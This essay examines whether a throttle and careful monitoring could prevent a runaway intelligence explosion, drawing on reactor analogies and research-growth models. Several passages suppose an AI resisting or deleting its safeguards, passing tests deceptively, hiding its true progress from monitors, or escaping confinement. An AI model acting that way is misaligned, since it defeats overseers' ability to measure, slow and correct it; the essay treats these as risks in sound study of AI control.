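# Would a throttle and careful monitoring make a runaway intelligence explosion unlikely?

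## The argument and what it assumes

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in AI ability driven by such a loop. Most of the fear is about a runaway intelligence explosion, which the people responsible can no longer slow, stop or steer.

Some people think a runaway intelligence explosion is unlikely as long as developers have a throttle and monitor progress carefully. A throttle is any means of deliberately limiting how fast AI improves AI, such as a cap on compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems), on the research that AI does with little human labour, or on the release of new generations. Monitoring means measuring how fast AI is improving, and how much of the improvement comes from AI, early enough to act. One objection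 is that a distracted or divided society could have such controls and fail to use them.

The British mathematician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, until human intelligence was "left far behind". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

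A Gizmodo article complains that writers almost always leave out that proviso, and *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) ends the quotation just before it. Yet the proviso is where Good dealt with control. He relied on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it in check, and on people following its instructions. He did not favor delay either, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Those who trust in a throttle want the builders to have control, and want that control to work before anyone has to rely on the machine being docile.

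The time the builders would have depends on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it. People call a takeoff hard or fast if it takes days to months, and soft or slow if it takes years; the online reference entry *AI Takeoff* also counts decades as soft. Loosemore and Goertzel compare an AI that needs five years to double its intelligence with one that needs two months. The technical difference could be as small as one AI needing a rare supercomputer and the other running on ordinary machines. But governments and companies would have time to adapt if the doubling took five years, and very little if it took two months.

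Recursive self-improvement has already begun, though slowly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. His early examples include AI that found better methods for training neural networks, AI that helped write the code of new AI systems, and AI that ran experiments to improve AI systems step by step. The restrictions he lists, which a law or company policy might impose, are careful monitoring, limits on how much ability may rise per month, enforced pauses at set levels of ability, and bans on some approaches. His paper is about the mathematics of growth, and he leaves open whether any of these restrictions would work.

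### The case for vigilance

In *Runaway AI not likely*, an April 2023 post to the futurist mailing list extropy-chat, LaForge (2023) was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that people must get alignment (making an AI's goals match human ones) right the first time, because a hard takeoff would leave no second chance. LaForge thought that "sufficient vigilance and caution" could make such a takeoff unlikely. He argued that a hard takeoff needs more and better hardware, and that an AI could hardly collect it on the scale required without drawing attention. The AI would therefore face a trade-off between speed and stealth. People would notice rapid improvement and step in, while gradual improvement would not be a hard takeoff and people could manage it.

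Both parts of this argument assume that someone will act. LaForge wrote that rapid improvement would be "noticeable and thereby avertable", but noticing it helps only if someone has a way to stop it and uses it. Gradual growth also helps only if someone uses the extra time, since an AI that gets a little better every month for several years may end up just as far above its makers as one that improved suddenly. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers both the advantages and the drawbacks of a slow takeoff. The upheaval becomes obvious before the situation turns apocalyptic, which leaves time to test weaker AIs and bring governments on board, but it would also be the usual muddle and hard for anyone to control.

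The premise about hardware is weaker than it looks. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves algorithms, data and training techniques, and these produce better AI that improves them further. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, such software gains could bring extremely dangerous abilities very suddenly, even without any single jump along the way. A developer that already owns a large data centre would not need to buy anything that outsiders would notice, though its own staff might still notice the fast growth.

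LaForge's idea of control is also narrower than some. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had distinguished an uncontrolled explosion, which could destroy everything people value, from a controlled one, which could benefit humanity enormously. They looked for control mainly in the AI's goals, because an AI's speed matters much less if its goals reliably match people's. LaForge relied instead on monitoring the AI and slowing it down. A throttle would not correct an AI's bad goals, but it would give people more time to try.

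Yudkowsky himself had sketched a throttle with monitoring more than twenty years earlier. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called it an "improvements counter" and recommended it for any program that rewrites itself. Suppose the program makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day, such as finding a new rule of thumb or a better setting for some parameter. In the more flexible version, the counter counts the improvements that no programmer has yet approved. At 10,000, it alerts the programmers. At 50,000, or fifty normal days' worth, the program stops trying to improve itself and waits for them. If the total still reaches 51,000, the program saves its state and shuts down. The check runs after every improvement because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

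This version works even when the programmers are absent. If they all leave for two weeks and the program keeps improving itself rapidly, unapproved improvements accumulate until the program halts. Most imagined safeguards, by contrast, stop the program only if someone is paying attention. This version does not protect against a programmer who is present but bored, since approving improvements without checking them takes almost no effort.

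Yudkowsky acknowledged other weaknesses in the counter. It counts improvements without measuring how good they are, so a few very good ones would not trigger it, and a program might reach general intelligence within its first 50,000. The program might also delete the counter after mistaking it for a bug. A more mature AI would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement, and might not go along with it. "Beyond a certain point, safeguards must be cooperative", he wrote, meaning that the AI's own goals have to give it a reason to slow down. He called the counter "only a makeshift safeguard" but still wanted every self-improving system to have one. For the most capable systems, the throttle therefore depends on the AI's cooperation, as with Good's docile machine.

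### Two reasons to expect slow growth anyway

In addition to relying on monitoring, LaForge gave two technical reasons why an AI could not improve itself very fast. If those reasons were strong enough, the quality of the monitoring would hardly matter.

One is Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. He proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A behavioural property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

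The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose, for example, that a checker could decide whether any given program doubles every number it receives. Someone could then test whether a program P stops on an input x by writing a new program Q, which runs P on x, discards the result, and then doubles whatever number the user supplied. Q doubles every number if P stops on x, and never outputs anything if P runs for ever. The checker's answer for Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on x, for any P and x, which Turing had proved no program can do.

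LaForge inferred that even an expert AI programmer cannot tell in advance whether its new code will work on all inputs or trap it in an endless loop, so it has to test and debug, which takes time. He also concluded that at least two AIs would have to take turns improving each other and restoring each other from backup. No single AI, he argued, could become superhuman at everything, because the trade-offs would leave it stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve.

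Testing is necessary, but the rest does not follow. The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about all programs. A self-improving AI has a far easier task, because it only needs to find one change that helps and can discard any candidate it cannot judge. For example, it could write a hundred versions of a routine, give each of them ten seconds on each of a thousand test problems, reject any that run out of time, and keep the best one if it beats the current version. Rice's theorem does not prevent any of this. The time limit stops endless loops, though it also rejects some good but slow programs, and a stored copy of the old version serves the same purpose as LaForge's second AI. People also sometimes prove particular programs correct. The theorem has always applied to human programmers too, and they have still improved software.

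Testing still takes resources and may miss faults. Missed faults matter more for safety than for speed, because tests that reward ability could pass a successor whose goals have shifted. The theorem also limits the overseers, as LaForge conceded, because no general procedure can read an AI's code and certify it safe. They have to test each particular system, and a capable one might behave well only during the test.

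His other technical reason is that knowledge, outside perhaps pure mathematics, comes from experiment and observation. An AI that had trained on the whole internet would still be limited to what humans know, including errors and spam. The main point is sound, though it understates what an AI that had read everything could learn by combining known facts. How much the need for experiments would slow an AI depends on which ones it has to run. Loosemore and Goertzel give the example of an AI that wants faster chips and must wait for a silicon crystal to grow. They grant that some processes can't be sped up. They suspect that a clever enough experimenter could often find a quicker experiment, but admit that nobody can know this ahead of time.

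Experiments on AI software are easier to adapt. They run on computers, and a good researcher, human or AI, can design them better, run them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. The forum post *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists experiments that need a lot of computing power among the bottlenecks that might prevent dramatically faster progress. It concludes that none of the bottlenecks is decisive, and urges AI companies to monitor for early signs that AI is accelerating AI progress.

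An example with invented numbers shows why a need for experiments slows growth without capping it. Generation time is the time that one trip around the self-improvement loop takes. Suppose it is six months, five for thinking and coding and one for running experiments, and each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the one before. Two generations a year multiply ability by 1.5², or 2.25. If AI then does the thinking and coding in practically no time, the month of experiments still limits progress to twelve generations a year, a sixfold speed-up. But twelve generations multiply ability by 1.5¹², or about 130. The gain per generation might well shrink as good ideas run out, and growth could then fade. Ord proves that a fixed minimum generation time rules out the most extreme kind of growth, in which the curve heads for infinity at a finite date, but a 130-fold increase in a year would still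 be enough to worry about.

The experiments do support LaForge's argument in a way he did not mention. They are a natural bottleneck, and because they consume compute, whoever controls the compute can slow them further.

### The five assumptions

Neither Rice's theorem nor the need for experiments makes a runaway unlikely without help, so the argument has to rest on the throttle and the people watching it. Spelled out, it needs five things to be true:

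1. Acceleration shows up in time.
2. A throttle exists that acts faster than the growth.
3. Whoever holds the throttle uses it.
4. The throttle covers every developer able to start a runaway.
5. The AI does not defeat the measurement or the throttle.

Assumptions 1 and 2 require that detecting the acceleration, deciding what to do and carrying it out take less time in total than remains before the growth can no longer be stopped. Suppose that three doublings of intelligence separate the first detectable sign from the point of no return. If a doubling takes five years, there are fifteen years to act. If it takes two months, there are only six months, and a government that needs a year to agree on a response will be too late even with perfect instruments and a perfect throttle. A monitoring scheme that is ample for a slow takeoff can therefore be useless in a fast one.

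The objection about distraction and division is an objection to assumption 3, which is more demanding for some designs than for others. If a system runs until somebody stops it, a person has to make an unwelcome and possibly expensive decision on evidence that colleagues will dispute. A system like Yudkowsky's counter, which stops until somebody approves, requires only that people do not approve carelessly. Commercial pressure works against both designs, but it takes more pressure to overcome a default of stopping.

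Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, supplied the classic attack on assumption 4. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". He similarly argued that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the rival. Vinge presented this as a certainty, which is more than the argument supports. The argument is strong when one careful developer competes with many careless ones, but weaker if only a handful of developers could start a runaway at all and each can check on the others.

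Vinge also attacked assumption 5. He compared a confined superintelligence to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have years to plan an escape, since a year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the captors' time. This argument against locking up a superintelligence is hard to answer. But a throttle has the more modest purpose of keeping AI from reaching that level before people are ready, and it has a less capable AI to restrain if people use it early. The assumptions are therefore linked, because the longer acceleration goes unnoticed or unanswered, the more capable the AI that the throttle eventually has to restrain.

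Whether people *could* prevent a runaway depends mostly on assumptions 1, 2 and 5, which concern instruments, speed and the AI's behaviour. Assumptions 3 and 4, which concern people, also affect whether they *will* prevent one, so someone can consistently believe that prevention is possible and doubt that it will happen.

The argument requires all five assumptions to be true, which can be much less likely than any one of them being true. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For an overall chance of 90%, each assumption would need a chance of about 98%.

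The five assumptions are surely not independent. A commercial or military race would make developers slower to use a throttle and less willing to join a common one, so assumptions 3 and 4 would both be less likely to hold. A very fast takeoff would do the same to assumptions 1 and 2. If each assumption is 90% likely, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 50%, if no two ever fail at once, to 90%, if they always hold or fail together. For an intermediate case, suppose there is an 80% chance of no race, with each assumption 99% likely, and a 20% chance of a race, with each 54% likely. Each assumption is still 90% likely overall. If the assumptions are independent of one another within each scenario, the chance that all five hold is about 77%.

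Correlation of this sort helps the argument, but in the racing world the chance that all five hold is under 5%, and several are likely to fail at once. Anyone who relies on a good throttle to make up for late detection, or on a cooperative AI to make up for a careless developer, is assuming that failures happen one at a time.

These are all probabilities that the safeguards hold. Subtracting any of them from 1 doesn't give the probability of a runaway, because growth may stop for other reasons even if an assumption fails and removes a barrier. Ord allows that the gains from self-improvement may quickly fizzle out. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* observes that in billions of years no recursive process on Earth has spiralled completely out of control, since each has met some limit. This is only mildly reassuring, because we wouldn't be here to observe one that had, but it does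 suggest that feedback loops usually meet limits.

The AI might also choose not to improve itself. Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that an AI would have the same reason as humans to fear a more capable successor, which might not share its goals. This is less reassuring if AI systems do the research because their developers tell them to, or if they solve the alignment problem for themselves. Salib thinks his arguments should lower estimates of existential risk, but he still favours careful regulation because an AI that never improves itself could do as much harm as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

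If there is a 59% chance that all five assumptions hold, there is a 41% chance that at least one fails. Suppose, for illustration, that one in four such failures leads to a runaway. The chance of a runaway is then about 10%, which some people would call unlikely, though few engineers would accept that risk of failure in a bridge.

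## Nuclear reactors, a chain reaction with a working throttle

Writers on the intelligence explosion often compare it to a nuclear reactor, a self-reinforcing process that people run every day with a throttle and instruments. Yudkowsky told the story of the first reactor in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might take off. He and Nate Soares returned to reactors in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which warns against building superintelligence. The book gives the Chernobyl disaster as an example of people minimizing and ignoring a catastrophic risk, according to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas.

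The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 under the stands of a football stadium at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some of them split other uranium atoms, which release more. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Adding uranium raised k, because neutrons had more atoms to hit before they escaped. The throttle was a set of control rods, wooden strips with cadmium nailed to them, which lowered k by absorbing neutrons.

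Fermi could tell how close the pile was to the danger point before it got there. A few uranium atoms are always splitting spontaneously, so there are stray neutrons even in a pile with k below 1. Each stray neutron leads to k more, then k², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−k) neutrons in all. That is 10 neutrons if k is 0.9, 100 if k is 0.99 and 1,000 if k is 0.999. The neutron level rises more and more steeply as k approaches 1, but it still levels off as long as k is below 1. As the pile grew, the team took readings every shift and calculated an index that would fall to 1 when the reaction could sustain itself. The index was 390 at the 15th layer, 270 at the 25th and 149 at the 36th. Fermi calculated that it would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team kept the rods in while they finished the pile.

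On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team drew out the last rod in small steps. After each step the neutron level rose, then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. Late in the morning an automatic safety rod shut the pile down because its trip level was too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 p.m. he had the last rod pulled out another twelve inches and announced that the level would now keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he stopped the reaction 28 minutes later. Those fourteen doublings raised the level 16,000-fold, although k was only 1.0006.

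### Why it took two minutes to double

Most neutrons cause the next fission almost at once. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary*, from a US Department of Energy handbook, gives a typical generation time of 0.00005 seconds, or 20,000 generations a second. If each generation is 0.06% larger than the one before, the neutrons double in about 1,155 generations, which would take 0.06 seconds. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the doubling time at a tenth of a second. Neutrons take longer to slow down in graphite, so the doubling time in Fermi's pile may have been closer to a second, which is still too fast for anyone to control by moving rods by hand.

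The pile was controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. According to the handbook's chapter *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed. They come from fission products that break down later, with half-lives of up to 55.7 seconds. The rest, called prompt neutrons, come straight from the fission. Delayed neutrons take about 12.5 seconds on average, which raises the average generation time to 0.08 seconds, about 1,600 times what it would be with prompt neutrons alone. With that average, 1,155 generations take a little over a minute and a half, which is close to the two minutes that Fermi's team saw, given how rough the calculation is.

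The delay slows the whole reaction because the reaction can't keep going without the late neutrons. If k is 1.0006 and 0.65% of the neutrons are late, k for prompt neutrons alone is about 0.994, so a chain of prompt neutrons dies out. Each late neutron starts a dwindling chain of about 170 neutrons, and the fissions in that chain produce about 1.1 new late neutrons. The reaction therefore grows by only about 10% per round, and each round takes about 12 seconds because the late neutrons take that long to appear.

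Suppose someone pulls the rod out further, until k is 1.0033. Each late neutron then starts a chain of about 310, which leaves behind two late neutrons instead of 1.1, and the reaction doubles in less than ten seconds. At a k of about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. Physicists call this point prompt critical. Beyond it, the reaction no longer has to wait for late neutrons. Fermi's throttle worked because the loop included this slow step and he stayed well below prompt critical. He would have lost much of his time to react before reaching that point, so a comfortable doubling time is a poor guide to how close the reaction is to it.

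### Chernobyl

The fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had control rods, emergency rods, automatic regulators and a computer that took in about 4,000 measurements. Its chain reaction still went out of control on 26 April 1986. Soviet experts at first put nearly all the blame on operators who had broken rules and switched off protections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this plausible at the time, but its *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design.

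The reactor had a second self-reinforcing loop. Its cooling water also absorbed neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer. Boiling could therefore raise k, which raised the power, which boiled more water. The design documents wrongly described steam as always slowing the reaction. With fuel that had been in use for a long time, losing all the water would have raised k by four to five times the margin between an ordinary chain reaction and a prompt critical one.

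The crew was preparing to test whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed to a stop. On the afternoon of 25 April they switched off the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required and the chief engineer had approved. The reactor then ran at half power for about 11 hours. Shortly after midnight its output dropped to 30 megawatts, for reasons that remain unclear. The plan called for 700 megawatts, but the crew could only get back to 200 because xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. They changed the plan on the spot and carried on.

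To keep the reactor going against the xenon, the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods. The rules required them to shut down if less than 15 rods' worth of absorption remained in the core. They broke this rule, probably without knowing it, because the instrument that gave the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a reading. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's staff thought the rule was meant to help them keep power even across the core. They did not know that boiling became more dangerous as the rods came out.

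They had also blocked an automatic shutdown that would have started when the turbine stopped. Procedures required this at low power, and the IAEA concluded that leaving the shutdown active might only have destroyed the reactor a little earlier.

Inserting a fully withdrawn control rod first raised k in the lower part of the core. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it when the rod was fully withdrawn. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water before the absorbing part arrived, and graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. A full insertion took 18 seconds.

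The test began at 01:23:04. The pumps slowed down, and the IAEA thinks the weaker flow produced more steam and began to raise k. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, disputed this in Nuclear Engineering International, writing that the flow fell by only 10% and the automatic regulator coped. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. According to a timeline in the same magazine, the alarms for a runaway rise in power went off three seconds later. The operating log records severe shocks and rods that stopped before they reached the bottom. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but the IAEA thinks the rods were probably decisive.

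The crew used the throttle, and it probably made things worse. The instruments did not show the danger in time (assumption 1), and the throttle was slower than the growth (assumption 2). Assumption 3, that whoever holds the throttle uses it, held on the night of the accident, but others had failed to act for years. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the rod problem in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and promised changes, but never made them. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and the matter was forgotten. This supports the objection about distraction, though the distracted people were those who put off the repair, not those at the controls.

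### The record since then

Chernobyl is a poor guide to other reactors. It is the only commercial power reactor to have destroyed itself in a runaway chain reaction, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the fuel melted from the heat it still gave off after the rods had stopped the chain reaction. Small experimental reactors have had fatal runaways, such as the US Army's SL-1 in 1961, where a rod came out too far during maintenance. Still, ordinary companies and governments have kept a dangerous feedback loop under control for decades, even with bored staff and tight budgets.

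Most reactors are designed to lose reactivity as they heat up, so a surge tends to slow itself before anyone reacts. Engineers also modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, several of which Russia still runs. They reduced the effect of steam on k, made the emergency rods faster, displayed the rod margin in the control room and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection. The record is good evidence that people can keep a throttle working for a long time if they fix what goes wrong.

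The reactor record is less comforting if one failure would be too many. One runaway in 20,000 reactor-years is excellent for a single reactor, but with 400 reactors it means about one every 50 years. Engineers also learned much from accidents, and a runaway intelligence explosion might leave no one able to learn from it. Adler, a former OpenAI employee who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers a scheme to detect a misaligned AI early and switch it off. One objection is that the scheme itself would have to work the first time it mattered. Adler is torn about how strong this objection is, since it should be possible to make such a scheme more robust. Developers could at least rehearse a throttle on weaker systems, much as Fermi's safety rod had an unplanned trial, though a throttle that passes may still not stop a stronger AI.

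### Where the comparison breaks down

Fermi had measured his materials before he relied on the rods. Earlier piles at Columbia University had reached a k of 0.87 and then 0.918, and his colleagues built 16 more experimental piles in Chicago in the two months before work began on the final one. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the final pile had few of today's safety measures. It had no containment building and stood in a major city, and high-school dropouts did the stacking. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge, did not ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fermi's understanding prevented a disaster, and that people understand AI far less well.

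Understanding clearly mattered, but it was not enough at Chernobyl, where the operators lacked the understanding of the rods that others had. Understanding can also be incomplete. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test that had about three times the expected yield because its designers had thought that one form of lithium would not react. They concede that a similar surprise in Fermi's pile could have raised k faster than anyone could throw in cadmium.

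AI research has no agreed equivalent of k. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed asking how many further improvements each improvement to a self-improving AI sets off. He acknowledged that this is hard to count, because neutrons are all alike but an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and discoveries have no common unit. In his 2013 paper, he used k only as a metaphor for three possible futures. If k is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually and people have some chance to react. In the third future, AI is "prompt critical" because it can rewrite its software or get more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

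A reader of the 2008 post objected that Fermi succeeded because he had a precise model, whereas Yudkowsky offered only general warnings that models can fail. The objection is fair, so the story of the pile cannot show whether AI is close to a runaway or far from one. Without a model like Fermi's to predict when a runaway would begin, a developer can only leave a wide margin and guess how wide it should be. After every harmless step, colleagues who want to go faster can argue that the margin was too large.

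Another difference is that neutrons do not plan. As Yudkowsky remarks, a heap of uranium bricks will not try to push a control rod back out, but an AI might resist its controls if they stood in the way of its goals. Reactor operators can also assume that their instruments will be wrong only by accident, whereas a capable AI could have a reason to make its progress look slower than it is.

The slow part of the loop is also harder to speed up in a reactor. Fission products decay at a fixed rate, so a faster reaction cannot make the delayed neutrons come sooner. The slow parts of AI research include experiments, training runs and building chip factories, and speeding them up is one of the jobs developers give AI.

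## Growth models of automated AI research

The nearest thing AI research has to a reactor's k is a number called r, the returns to research. It comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let R be the amount of research that goes into improving it. Then:

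growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The returns to research are r = λ/β. In steady growth, software doubles r times for every doubling of research effort.

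If people do the research, A can keep growing at the same rate only if R keeps rising. AI changes this because better software gets more research out of the same chips. If AI does all the research, R equals C × A, where C is the compute that the developer gives it, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β (equivalently, if r is above 1), each software improvement raises the growth rate, so growth accelerates even without more chips. If r is below 1, growth slows down.

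Suppose that λ is 1 and r is 2, so β is ½. The growth rate is then proportional to the square root of A. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of about 1.41, so the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four take 4.2, 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 20 months in total. A would then be infinite, which is impossible for real software, but growth could still be alarming even if the equation stopped holding long before that date. The tenth doubling, which makes the software about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start, comes less than three weeks before the final date.

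A measures efficiency here, not cleverness. If an AI becomes 1,000 times as efficient without getting cleverer, the effect is the same as having 1,000 times as many researchers of the same ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this is really an explosion of labour. Growth could be faster than the equation implies, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

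### Why a cap on compute is not enough

Now suppose the developer holds R constant instead of letting it rise with A. Then only the factor A^(−β) changes the growth rate, and it slows growth as ideas get harder to find. In the same example, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before: 6 months, then 8.5, 12, 17 and 24. Ten doublings take about 37 years instead of 20 months.

Capping compute does not hold R constant. Compute was fixed in the runaway example above, and progress still accelerated because the same chips did 1,000 times as much research by the end. A single cut does not help much either. Halving the compute at the start would make every doubling take twice as long, so the series would take about 41 months instead of 20, but each doubling would still be shorter than the last. To hold R constant, the developer has to keep cutting the compute for automated research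 as A rises.

| Compute for automated research | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |
| Falls by 29% over each doubling | Equally long | 5 years |
| Falls by half over each doubling | 1.41 times as long | 37 years |

A developer who wants to do this has to know how fast A is rising, and nobody outside the companies knows that with any precision. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Some are about threefold a year, and one is tenfold. If the efficiency of running AI improves at a similar pace, a developer who expected a threefold gain would cut the compute for automated research by two-thirds over the year. If the gain was actually tenfold,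 the developer would end the year with more than three times as much automated research as intended.

A cap on a company's total compute also leaves a gap, because the company can move chips from other work to automated research. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Proposals for international compute caps would therefore also need to limit what the compute is used for, unless research turns out to depend on compute much more heavily than this simple model allows.

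### Estimates of r

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and colleagues at Forethought tried to estimate r from the history of AI software. Davidson and Tom Houlden used a middle value of 1.2 and treated anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. The forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives separate estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. These estimates also fall on both sides of 1. Much of the probability lies above 1, but according to the post, the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect.

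A rough way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use central values of threefold growth a year for both, which gives an r of 1. But the lowest estimate of software progress they list is 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training in small models. If research effort triples every year, that estimate gives an r of about 0.4, and the estimate of tenfold a year gives about 2.1. So estimates of r differ largely because researchers disagree about how fast software has been improving.

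Whether r is just above or just below 1 matters less than one might think. If the first doubling again takes six months and λ is 1, ten doublings take about twelve years when r is 0.8, five years when it is 1, and three years when it is 1.2. The doublings speed up only in the last case, but most governments would also find it hard to keep up with a thousandfold gain in five years.

The simple model also treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), who gives this example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible and divides AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the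 share of research tasks it can do at all. Neither can sustain an explosion alone. If only efficiency improves, the AI ends up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks.

Capability progress and efficiency progress each have their own r, and both values must exceed 1 for a software-driven explosion. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined. No explosions occur in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but they occur in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Developers could measure this rate better than anyone else, and they would need it to decide how quickly to cut back automated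 research.

These estimates concern what would happen if AI took over more and more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself, with people still doing much of the work. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the productivity of AI research, a gain of about 15% per point. A rough calculation from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers puts the actual gain since coding agents arrived at about 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half, so the loop does not sustain itself.

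This is mildly reassuring, but the 9% figure has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon. The calculation also leaves out growth in compute and in the number of human researchers, both of which still contribute to AI progress.

They also expect growth spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. For example, if code already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress would speed up while AI improved the easy parts, then stall when the hard parts held back the rest. During a spurt, it would be hard to tell whether a runaway had begun.

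### Generation time

In the equations so far, an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, the developer has to find the improvement, test it, and then train and deploy a new model. Ord therefore models progress as a series of steps, each taking one generation time.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the extreme case in 1985. In his scenario, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. After four years they have made infinitely many doublings. Ord proves that growth towards infinity at a finite date always requires infinitely many generations of improvement to fit into a finite time, so the time per generation must shrink towards zero fairly quickly. The gains must also add up without limit, but each gain can be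 tiny.

However large the gain per generation, A can become infinite at a finite date only if the total time taken by all generations is finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit, so there is no such date. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite, and A can become infinite at a finite date even if each generation adds less than the one before.

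A minimum generation time therefore acts as a throttle, as the wait for delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile. Ord thinks there will probably be a natural minimum. A loop that requires a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades, and one that requires a better initial training process takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but a loop that changes only the scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements. With a minimum generation time, growth would speed up as AI replaced slow human work, settle into a fast but steady exponential once generations could not get any shorter, and level off at some ceiling.

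A company could also set a minimum time between generations, for example by waiting three months before each new generation starts work on the next. A waiting period is much easier to check than a cut in compute in step with A, because the efficiency of software is hard to measure. But it limits only how often AI improves, not how much it improves each time. Suppose that each generation adds the square of its own ability, starting from 1. Ability never becomes infinite, but it reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the next five generations, which take fifteen months in total. A waiting period therefore also needs a limit on the gain per generation. It would also have to cover scaffolds and other fast loops, or the company could keep one model for three months and improve everything around it.

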